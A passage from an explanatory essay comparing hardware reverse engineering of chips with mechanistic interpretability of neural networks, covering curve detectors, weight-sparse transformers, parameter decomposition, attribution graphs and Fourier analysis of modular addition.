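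The project took months, partly because Klix and colleagues had to write many of their tools. They then automated more of the work and tested it on an open-source signal-processing design, using its documentation to check the result. The new tools assigned over 90% of the gates to structures. An expert who didn't know the design's purpose was given the resulting program and drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one. This took only a few days. The test is better evidence than the iPhone study because the correct answer was available, but the netlist had only about 1,000 gates and a purpose similar to Maggie's.

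According to Karadağ and colleagues, these last two steps remain largely unexplored. For sensemaking, researchers have proposed nothing beyond manual analysis by experts.

### How much do these methods recover?

Subramanyan and colleagues measured the share of gates that their program could place in a recognised module without human help. The table gives the results for some of their designs.

| Design | Gates | Placed in a module |
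|---|---|---|
| Voting machine | 1,360 | 45% |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 61% |
| 16-bit processor | 6,986 | 93% |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,164 | 76% |
| Floating-point unit | 14,291 | 73% |
| Large commercial-style chip | 168,730 | 68% |

The last design had 375,090 gates and similar elements, but more than half were redundant, such as pairs of inverters that cancel out. After removing these, the researchers analysed the rest in slightly over two hours.

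These percentages can make a chip seem better understood than it is. Azriel and colleagues warn that regular structures such as adders and registers often account for most of the gates and are the easiest to find. The irregular control logic may have fewer gates but reveal more about what the chip does. Klix and colleagues' program proved the function of 94% of the carry chains in its test designs, but the share of logic gates it identified as arithmetic ranged from 1% to 91% depending on the type of design. It was high for signal-processing circuits and low for processors.

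A partial analysis can still be useful. Subramanyan and colleagues added a hidden circuit of 56 gates to the voting machine. Anyone who pressed a secret sequence of seven keys could then redirect all later votes to one candidate. Although their program left more than half of the gates unidentified, it found a new switch that chose between the button a voter had pressed and a stored value. Such a switch would look suspicious in a voting machine. But the researchers already knew about the circuit, and they only argued that an analyst would probably notice it.

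Nearly all of these methods assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic when the netlist comes from microscope images. Suppose the software misses the wire that brings *c* into a full adder's carry logic and treats that input as 0. The carry output's truth table changes from 00010111 to 00000011, so it no longer matches the library, and a 32-column chain breaks in two. Most tests, including those by Leander and colleagues and by Xu and Pagliarini, avoid this problem because they use netlists made with a synthesiser rather than extracted from chips.

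Published work on extraction also lags behind industry. Most of the studies Karadağ and colleagues reviewed used manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010, and only four used the newer kind of transistor that appeared around 2012. Specialised companies and government agencies may be able to do more, but they publish little.

Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce the published results. Only 31 of the 187 papers they reviewed came with public code or data, and the team could reproduce the key results of seven. Most of the other attempts failed because test data or evaluation tools were missing. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the remaining results, but the low figure is not evidence that those results are wrong.

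## Can a neural network be read from its weights in the same way?

Anyone who has a neural network's weights already has its complete wiring, without needing acid or microscopes and without extraction errors. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), researchers commonly drew diagrams of the weights when backpropagation, the usual way to calculate how each weight affects the loss, first came into wide use. But a weight of 0.4 from unit 12 to unit 87 means little to someone who doesn't know what the two units respond to. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore recommends understanding the units before the weights between them.

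### How InceptionV1 builds a curve detector

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its ten curve detectors. They had already tested what these detectors respond to. Units near the input respond to edges at particular angles. Later units combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

In the last of these steps, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each rough curve detector to each full one. Olah and colleagues found that if both detectors prefer the same angle, the large positive weights form a curve across the grid, so the full detector is most active when the rough one is active all the way along a curve. If the two prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative.

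The wiring helps explain some of the earlier measurements. *Curve Detectors* reports that the rough detectors also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, but the full detectors don't. The negative weights would cancel this response. The curve detectors also take input from earlier units that respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, which partly accounts for the comb-like teeth in the optimised images.

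The whole circuit has about 50,000 weights, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. It can be described briefly because the network repeats the same wiring at different angles. Someone who understands one curve detector can rotate the explanation to get the other nine, and the same is true of many of the line and edge detectors. Shah estimates that this symmetry cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

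### Replacing a part instead of removing it

To check their account, the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The person who chose the values did not look at the original weights. The handmade detectors responded much like the originals to drawn curves with a range of angles and radii.

Replacing a part with one that does what the engineer thinks it does is a stricter test than ablation, which only tests whether the part matters. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that the sum digit of a half adder is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Removing the gates that produce the digit ruins it, as the engineer expects, so the mistake goes unnoticed. If the engineer replaces those gates with an OR gate, the digit is 1 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1, which shows that the description is wrong.

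An exact copy of the weights would also pass, but a short program that generates 50,000 weights from a few rules must capture some of the circuit's regularities, especially if whoever wrote it hasn't seen the original weights.

The handmade detectors were worse than the learned ones at ignoring colour and texture. Drawn curves hardly test this, so the two sets would probably match less closely on photographs. A more demanding test would be to put the handmade detectors into InceptionV1 and see whether it still classified photographs correctly. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

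The list of curve detectors was also incomplete. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find more, which filled gaps between the angles that the known units covered. A researcher who treated each unit as one part would have missed these detectors because they were not apparent from individual units.

### Recurring patterns

Engineers can recognise an adder partly because they have seen many adders. Biologists have looked for similar recurring patterns, called motifs, in networks that nobody designed. In 2002, Milo and colleagues proposed a way to find them by counting. They counted every small pattern of connections in a network, then shuffled the connections many times while keeping the number at each node the same, and counted again:

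Z = (count in the real network − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

A pattern with a high Z is a motif. The feed-forward loop, in which one node affects a second and both affect a third, is a motif in both gene regulation and a worm's nervous system. The half adder also contains this pattern. Input A feeds the gate that computes N, and both A and N feed one of the sum digit's gates.

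Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "motif" from biology. One motif repeats the same wiring at different angles, as in the curve detectors. Another, called "unioning over cases", occurs in a circuit for dog heads. InceptionV1 has separate units for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right, as this account predicts.

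The third motif is superposition. One unit detects cars by combining a detector for windows at the top with one for wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two because dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place.

The researchers recognised these patterns by eye, and Milo and colleagues' method would not have found them. Olah points out that the traditional study of motifs relies on networks with very few connections. If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, shuffling those connections changes nothing, so no pattern can be more common than expected.

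### What happens to the chip engineer's steps

The same density makes it harder to sort the parts of a neural network into modules. A NAND gate has two inputs, whereas each ordinary unit in the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reads all 768 numbers in the residual stream and writes to all 768. The residual stream also carries every component's output to every later layer, so a component in the first layer can directly affect one in the last. According to Karadağ and colleagues, one way to find a chip's control logic is to look for gates that connect to many parts of the circuit, but in a transformer nearly every component connects to many others.

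Ignoring the weaker connections can help, but it isn't always safe, because many weak connections can have a large combined effect. In the talk, Olah mentions work by Filan and colleagues, who applied clustering algorithms to the weights of trained networks. Their method resembles partitioning a netlist, though it did not come from chip engineering.

An engineer identifies a module by comparing it with a library of standard parts. Neural networks have no such library, though there are hints that researchers could compile one. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks and suggested that there might eventually be a "periodic table" of visual features, but they called the evidence anecdotal. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well. Polysemantic units make matching harder because one unit may belong to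 several unrelated parts.

Attention adds a problem that has only a mild equivalent in chips. What a head copies from position j to position i is

copied vector = attention from i to j × W × (residual stream at j)

where W is a fixed table of weights, but the amount of attention depends on the text. Bushnaq and colleagues' model reads up to 512 tokens, so each head can connect 131,328 pairs of positions, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. A chip also changes its connections when a control signal selects one register instead of another. But a control signal usually has only a few settings, and an engineer can examine each of them.

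Equivalence checking fails for a simpler reason. Suppose that part of a network computes 0.98A + 1.01B + 0.02. A solver that checks whether this equals A + B will find a counterexample immediately, although the part is clearly a good approximate adder. A more useful question is whether any input in a certain range makes the error larger than some tolerance:

Is there an x for which |network(x) − reference(x)| > ε?

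If A and B are between 0 and 1, the error here is never more than 0.03. Researchers can sometimes prove such limits for neural networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mentions work by Hadad and colleagues, who search for small parts of a network, called circuits, that provably agree with the whole model over a continuous range of inputs. This doesn't prove that a circuit does what a researcher thinks it does. That would require a formula for the task, and no one has such a formula for recognising a dog, for example.

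### A network that someone solved like a chip

There seems to be no published case of anyone using a chip engineer's netlist tools to reverse-engineer a trained neural network. The closest example is a puzzle described in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*. Jane Street, a trading firm, published all the weights of a network that output 0 for almost any text and challenged people to work out what it did. The weights were whole numbers, so the network had evidently not been trained.

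One solver, a student called Alex, simplified the network much as an engineer removes redundant gates. He merged units that only passed on a value and units with identical inputs, which reduced about 2 million units to 75,000. He then calculated the largest value each unit could take and gave the problem to a satisfiability program, which reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 but could not simplify the problem further.

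A plot of the layers' sizes showed the same pattern repeating 32 times, which led Alex to guess that the network was computing a hash function, a function that scrambles text and is very hard to reverse. He tried several common ones and found that MD5 gave the same values as the network's second-to-last layer. By recording the units' values, he could then match groups of units to the variables in MD5. He also found a bug that the puzzle's designers had not noticed.

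Simplifying the network made it smaller but did not reveal its purpose. Alex recognised MD5 because it is a standard hash function, and the comparison worked because the network computed it exactly. A trained language model would offer neither advantage.

### Training a network with fewer connections

One response is to train networks whose wiring is easier to read, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

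They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model fixed at its mean activation. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit in the otherwise intact model badly harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

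The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head at the end of the text uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the value of the second. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, including these nine. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the wiring alone, without knowing the task.

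Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold to detect a list inside another list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. If two of the ten tokens so far are opening brackets, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. If the list is twice as long but still has only two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one.

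Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found that the model made it on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Nobody had built the mistake into either kind of model, so this is some of the best evidence that studying sparse circuits can help researchers understand ordinary models. But the main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

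Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether even a single weight has a simple role. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. They then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied:

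recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and using it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, the opposite rule's recovery was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows how many of the non-zero weights had a rule that reliably passed on new text.

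| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design apart from sparsity, so they give the fairest comparison. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

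The main drawback is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model. They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with small translators that convert between sparse and dense activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

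### Splitting up the weights of an existing network

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find readable parts in a dense network without retraining it. In the earlier example with shape s and colour c, both units mix the two properties, but a researcher can separate their weights:

(u₁, u₂) = s × (1, 1) + c × (1, −1)

One part of the weights sends the shape signal equally to both units. The other sends the colour signal to them with opposite signs, so it cancels when the network adds the two units. Multiplying the colour part by any number therefore doesn't change the output.

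In general, Bushnaq and colleagues write each table of weights as a sum:

W ≈ Σ wᵢ rᵢᵀ

Each part i reads one direction of the input, rᵢ, and writes to one direction of the output, wᵢ. There can be more parts than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The parts must add up to the original weights, so their sum describes the network itself rather than a substitute with a different design.

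There are many ways to split a table of weights into parts. To choose one, the researchers train a second network to estimate how important each part is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part's importance is g, multiplying that part by any number between g and 1 should have little effect on the model's output. Training favours decompositions in which few parts are important for any one input.

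Every combination of such changes has to preserve the output, not just the removal of all the unimportant parts together. If the test only removed them all together, two parts that cancel each other could both count as unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the output. A lookup table with a separate part for every training text could also pass that weaker test. The 2025 version of the method tested random combinations, and the 2026 version also searches for the combinations that damage the output most.

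Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many of the parts had clear roles. In the attention layers, a part typically spanned several heads, so treating each head as a module would have divided the computation in the wrong places.

The parts do not yet reproduce the model accurately. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts switched on, but between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones, which is no better than the original after about a tenth of its training. After 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, the output differed moderately from the original, with a score of 0.83 on a measure where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, the score was 40.2, so parts that the method had labelled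 unimportant could still matter a great deal in some combinations.

To test their understanding, the researchers edited a part of the model that helps complete emoticons such as ":)", which made the model write "o" after the colon instead. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers also say they had picked a favourable case.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, aim for something closer to a netlist. They approximate each table of weights by a product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros:

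W ≈ AB

Signals now pass through intermediate units, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. Finding A and B takes little or no text, less than 1% of what the competing methods needed for the same accuracy. The circuits Yan and colleagues extracted also had fewer connections for the same performance. Yan and colleagues replaced single tables in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and, with some further training, all 48 tables in the layers of GPT-2 small. Their method makes the wiring sparse, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret the new units.

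### Tracing one answer at a time

In 2025, Anthropic published a method that works on much larger models, including ones that people use every day. It replaces the layers of ordinary units with a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute made of features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. For a single prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to others and to the answer:

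contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t on this prompt

The best-known example is a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, "Austin".

The method holds attention fixed at its values for that prompt, which avoids the problem of changing connections. The graph therefore can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Gao and colleagues add that the weights between features are noisy across all prompts taken together, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. Kamath and colleagues later explained some of the attention, but the results are often complicated because the computation is spread over several heads.

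Bushnaq and colleagues, who draw similar graphs for the parts in their own method, point out the more basic limit that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph alone. A graph for the half adder with inputs 1 and 0 would show which gates contributed to the sum digit, but not what the gates would do if both inputs were 1. A reader could work out both from a netlist. The transcoder may also reach the same answer as the original model by different steps, because it has a different design.

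### From weights to programs

Some researchers have recovered a program from a neural network, as Klix and colleagues did from Apple's chip. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. A finite-state machine is a list of states and the rules for moving between them, and engineers describe a chip's control logic in the same way. A newer method, MIPS, simplifies small recurrent networks and turns them into Python code. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, says it needs no human interpretation. Huang and colleagues, cited in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, did something similar for small transformers.

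All of these networks had learned tasks that a short program can do, but even for such tasks the weights may give only an approximate answer. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) studied a small network trained only to detect whether a row of 0s and 1s contained four consecutive 1s. Patterns in its weights revealed where the four 1s were with just over 82% accuracy.

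### Wiring maps of the fly brain

Neuroscientists who have a connectome, the wiring map of a brain, still don't know the strength of each connection or how each neuron responds to its inputs. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to estimate these unknowns for 64 cell types in the parts of the fruit fly's visual system that detect motion. They built an artificial network with the fly's connections and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion in videos.

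The researchers had not trained the network on recordings from flies, but its units' responses agreed with measurements of real neurons from 26 studies. Researchers can evidently infer a lot about what each neuron does from the wiring and the task together. These don't determine every parameter value, since different values can solve the same task. The method also wouldn't work as well for a part of the brain whose task nobody knows.

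Lappalainen and colleagues also found that this approach is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to few others. Fly brains already have such sparse connections, whereas Gao and colleagues had to impose them on their transformers.

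## What do frequency analysis, linearisation and model reduction reveal?

Besides tracing wires, engineers rewrite complicated systems in simpler terms. Frequency analysis splits a signal into waves, linearisation replaces a curved response with a straight line, and model reduction drops variables that hardly affect the output. Researchers have used frequency analysis and linearisation to explain neural networks in detail, but have used model reduction mainly on biological neurons.

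### Addition modulo 113

In 1807, while studying heat, Joseph Fourier used sums of sines and cosines to represent other functions. Engineers use the same idea to find, for example, the hum of mains electricity in a recording. The hum may be invisible in the raw signal, but it shows up as a spike at 50 or 60 hertz. For a signal with n values, e(0) to e(n − 1), the strength of frequency k is given by

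strength² = (Σ e(a) cos(wa))² + (Σ e(a) sin(wa))², where w = 2πk/n

Both sums stay small unless part of the signal rises and falls k times over its length.

Frequency analysis also works on values that aren't ordered in time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches it, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network first converts each number into an embedding, a learned list of 128 values. The researchers treated each position in the list as a signal whose value changes as the input number goes from 0 to 112. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the embeddings, and the rest of the network used only five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

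These few frequencies suggested that the network adds angles. A clock does this modulo 12. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three hours is a turn of 90°, which makes 390°, or 30°, the position of one o'clock. The network represents a number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), the position of a clock hand at the angle wa. Adding two angles requires multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

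sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The final weights then give each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, which is higher than for any other answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. But the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one frequency to another. If the network added the five cosines with equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

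Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablating frequencies instead of units. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the sine and cosine for each of the five frequencies halved the loss. Removing those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

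Removing parts of the network improves it, probably because those parts were left over from memorisation. Nanda and colleagues had trained the network on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon memorised them, but its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the adding circuit had grown steadily from about pass 1,400, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

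Fourier analysis came to this work from mathematics that engineers and scientists share. Nanda and colleagues credit their general approach to earlier research on neural network circuits, including work by Olah's group. A 2026 study, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the same trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers shown as images. But waves suit this task unusually well because counting modulo 113 goes round in a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies related mathematical operations, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

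### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can have the same frequencies and still combine them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two networks to add modulo 59: an ordinary transformer and a network with constant attention, which could not use attention to multiply. The embeddings formed circles in both, so the frequencies alone could not show whether the networks added in the same way.

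Zhong and colleagues proposed that the second network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. The midpoint may be on either side of the centre, but absolute values remove this ambiguity. If t is w(a + b)/2, then |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which is the cosine of w(a + b). ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

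clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Because of the extra factor, the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. In tests, the score depended on the difference between the numbers in the network with constant attention but not in the ordinary transformer.

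When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network actually use the same algorithm. Before the ReLU, a typical unit in the first layer computes

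cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants. If the two constants are equal in every unit, the whole group of units with that frequency depends on only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, multiplied by two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of the original clock networks and found that two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation within such a group, just as in a pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally in practice.

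*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both kinds of network in the same way, as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In a network that adds modulo 59, the activity of units with frequency 15 repeats about every four numbers, which narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. Other frequencies narrow it further.

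This dispute is mostly about the steps between the inputs and the logits. The ablations in the original study are still good evidence that its network needs the five frequencies, and the cosine formula explained 95% of the variation in that network's logits. Both results are weaker evidence about how the network combines the two inputs.

### Addition in language models

Larger models also represent numbers with waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. A Fourier transform of one model's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A period of 10 suits decimal numbers because the last digit repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for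 periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a helix because it combines a line with circles.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching, inserting the helix's approximation instead of the real activation. In GPT-J, the real activation raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21. An approximation from the same number of principal components raised it by only 6.13. Attention heads carry the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, where later layers build a helix for the sum. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices, and they report that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either in the small network.

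There are other accounts of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nikankin and colleagues, who attribute arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb in individual units. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of errors in multiplication, cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. That finding is partly compatible with the helix, because a wave with a period of 10 represents the last digit.

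A spike in the spectrum doesn't guarantee that the model has a usable representation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, but also in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text, each with about 300 million parameters. The LSTM had the larger spike at period 10, but a linear probe did no better than chance at recovering a number's last digit from its embeddings. With the transformer's embeddings, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

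A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the embedding of a number below 1,000 is a single value,

e = last digit + B × the number formed by the other digits

For 473, this is 3 + 47B. If B is 0.001, all numbers ending in 3 have values close to 3, so the last digit is easy to read off. If B is 1, their values range from 3 to 102 and overlap almost completely with the values of numbers ending in 4. But the average for numbers ending in 4 is still exactly 1 higher than the average for those ending in 3. The spike depends only on these averages, so it is equally large in both cases. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed.

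The probe would still not show that the model uses the digit. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this with interventions in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not add modulo 12, even though it represents the months in a circle and small networks add modulo 113 on circles.

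The researchers showed this by patching activations from month questions into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases the model then wrote the predicted total, such as 14, or the total plus 100, and it never wrote a month. They also found 28 units in layer 18 that compute the sum for all the tasks. Each unit's activation repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting these 28 units to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other units in the layer's feed-forward part reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 indicate whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers ablated only these two, the model gave more probability to nearby totals of the wrong parity.

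This study is the strongest of these studies of language models, because it identifies both the frequencies and the units that use them. Frequency analysis alone would not have been enough, because the months do form a circle in the model. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not find out how it turns 14 into February.

### Linearisation and operating points

Engineers often want to know how a device responds to a small signal on top of a steady one. They call the steady condition the operating point and replace the device's curved response with its slope there:

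f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀) δ

The current through a diode, for example, grows about 2.7-fold for every extra 25 millivolts. At 1 milliamp, the slope is 0.04 milliamps per millivolt. For one extra millivolt, a linear approximation correctly predicts an increase of about 0.04 milliamps. For 100 extra millivolts, it predicts a total of 5 milliamps, but the real current would be about 55.

White-noise analysis, by contrast, measures the average of a unit's slopes at many operating points. Attribution patching is also a form of linearisation.

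Recurrent networks need a further step because their activations change over time. Yang and Wang describe a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013. If r is the list of activations and F(r) is how fast each one changes, the steps are:

1. Search for states where |F(r)|² is as small as possible. At a fixed point it is zero, so the network stays there unless something disturbs it.
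2. At each such state, calculate the Jacobian J, a table of slopes in which Jᵢⱼ is how much Fᵢ changes per small change in rⱼ.
3. Use J to predict what happens to a small disturbance Δr:

   dΔr/dt ≈ J Δr

Each direction has an eigenvalue, which is negative if the disturbance shrinks in that direction and positive if it grows. If the eigenvalue is close to 0, the disturbance persists, so the network can use that direction as a memory.

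### A memory for three bits

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network that stores three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally delivers a brief positive or negative pulse, and the corresponding output has to keep showing the sign of that input's latest pulse. The network therefore has to be able to hold any of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs until a new pulse arrives.

One unit with a connection to itself can hold one bit:

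dr/dt = −r + tanh(2r + input)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Without input, r has fixed points at 0.96, −0.96 and 0. The slope of the right-hand side is about −0.8 at the outer two, so small disturbances die away and the bit does not change. At 0 the slope is +1, so any disturbance grows until the unit reaches one of the outer points. A negative pulse that lasts long enough to push r from 0.96 past 0 will therefore flip the bit.

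Three separate units of this kind have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points. Eight are stable and form the corners of a cube if each unit's activation is one coordinate. Another 12 have exactly one unit at 0 and are stable in every direction but one. Each lies midway along an edge of the cube and is the tipping point between two memories that differ in one bit. The remaining seven are unstable in two or three directions.

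The network that Sussillo and Barak trained was much harder to understand because its many units were all interconnected. Their search still found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, with tipping points between them. A pulse moved the network past a tipping point and into the neighbouring memory. The linear descriptions at these points explained how the network stores and changes its bits, although no single unit stored a bit.

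A network that has to store a continuous quantity needs a different arrangement. Yang and Wang give the example of a task in which a monkey feels a vibration, waits a few seconds, and judges whether a second vibration has a higher frequency. In a network trained on this task, the activations during the wait settled at different fixed points for different frequencies, and these points lay roughly along a line. One eigenvalue was near 0, and its eigenvector ran along the line. The network could therefore hold any position on the line, while disturbances in other directions faded.

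This form of linearisation came to artificial networks through computational neuroscience, but its mathematics comes from the general theory of dynamical systems, which engineers also use. It may be one of the more reliable tools for recurrent networks, judging by the comparison of methods that Lindsay cites.

### Linear descriptions of language models

A transformer doesn't settle into fixed points while it processes a text, but researchers can linearise it around a particular input. A network made only of ReLU units is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active. Language models are more complicated because they also multiply signals together, for example when attention weights multiply the information that a head copies.

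In 2025, James Golden worked around this for several openly available language models by holding the attention weights, normalisation factors and similar multipliers at their values for one text. The resulting linear system reproduced the model's output for that text almost exactly. Anthropic's attribution graphs also hold attention fixed, for a similar reason.

Suppose a unit multiplies its input by itself, so that f(x) = x². Holding one factor fixed at 3 gives the line 3x, which matches the unit at x = 3, where both give 9. At x = 4, the line gives 12, but the unit gives 16. The line is inaccurate even for a small change in input. At x = 3.1, it gives 9.3, but the unit gives 9.61. An engineer's linearisation would use the true slope at x = 3, which is 6, and predict 9.6 for x = 3.1.

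Golden's linear system can therefore reproduce an output exactly without predicting what would happen if the input changed slightly. Changing one word can also change where the heads attend, which produces a different linear system. To explain a model's general behaviour, a researcher would need to find what these systems have in common, or when the model switches from one to another. Sussillo and Barak had an easier problem, because a few fixed points and the paths between them covered everything their network had to do.

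### Fewer variables, same behaviour

Engineers use model reduction when a circuit has too many variables to simulate or understand. They look for a smaller model that gives nearly the same output for the inputs of interest. Suppose that a circuit responds to a switch being turned on with the voltage

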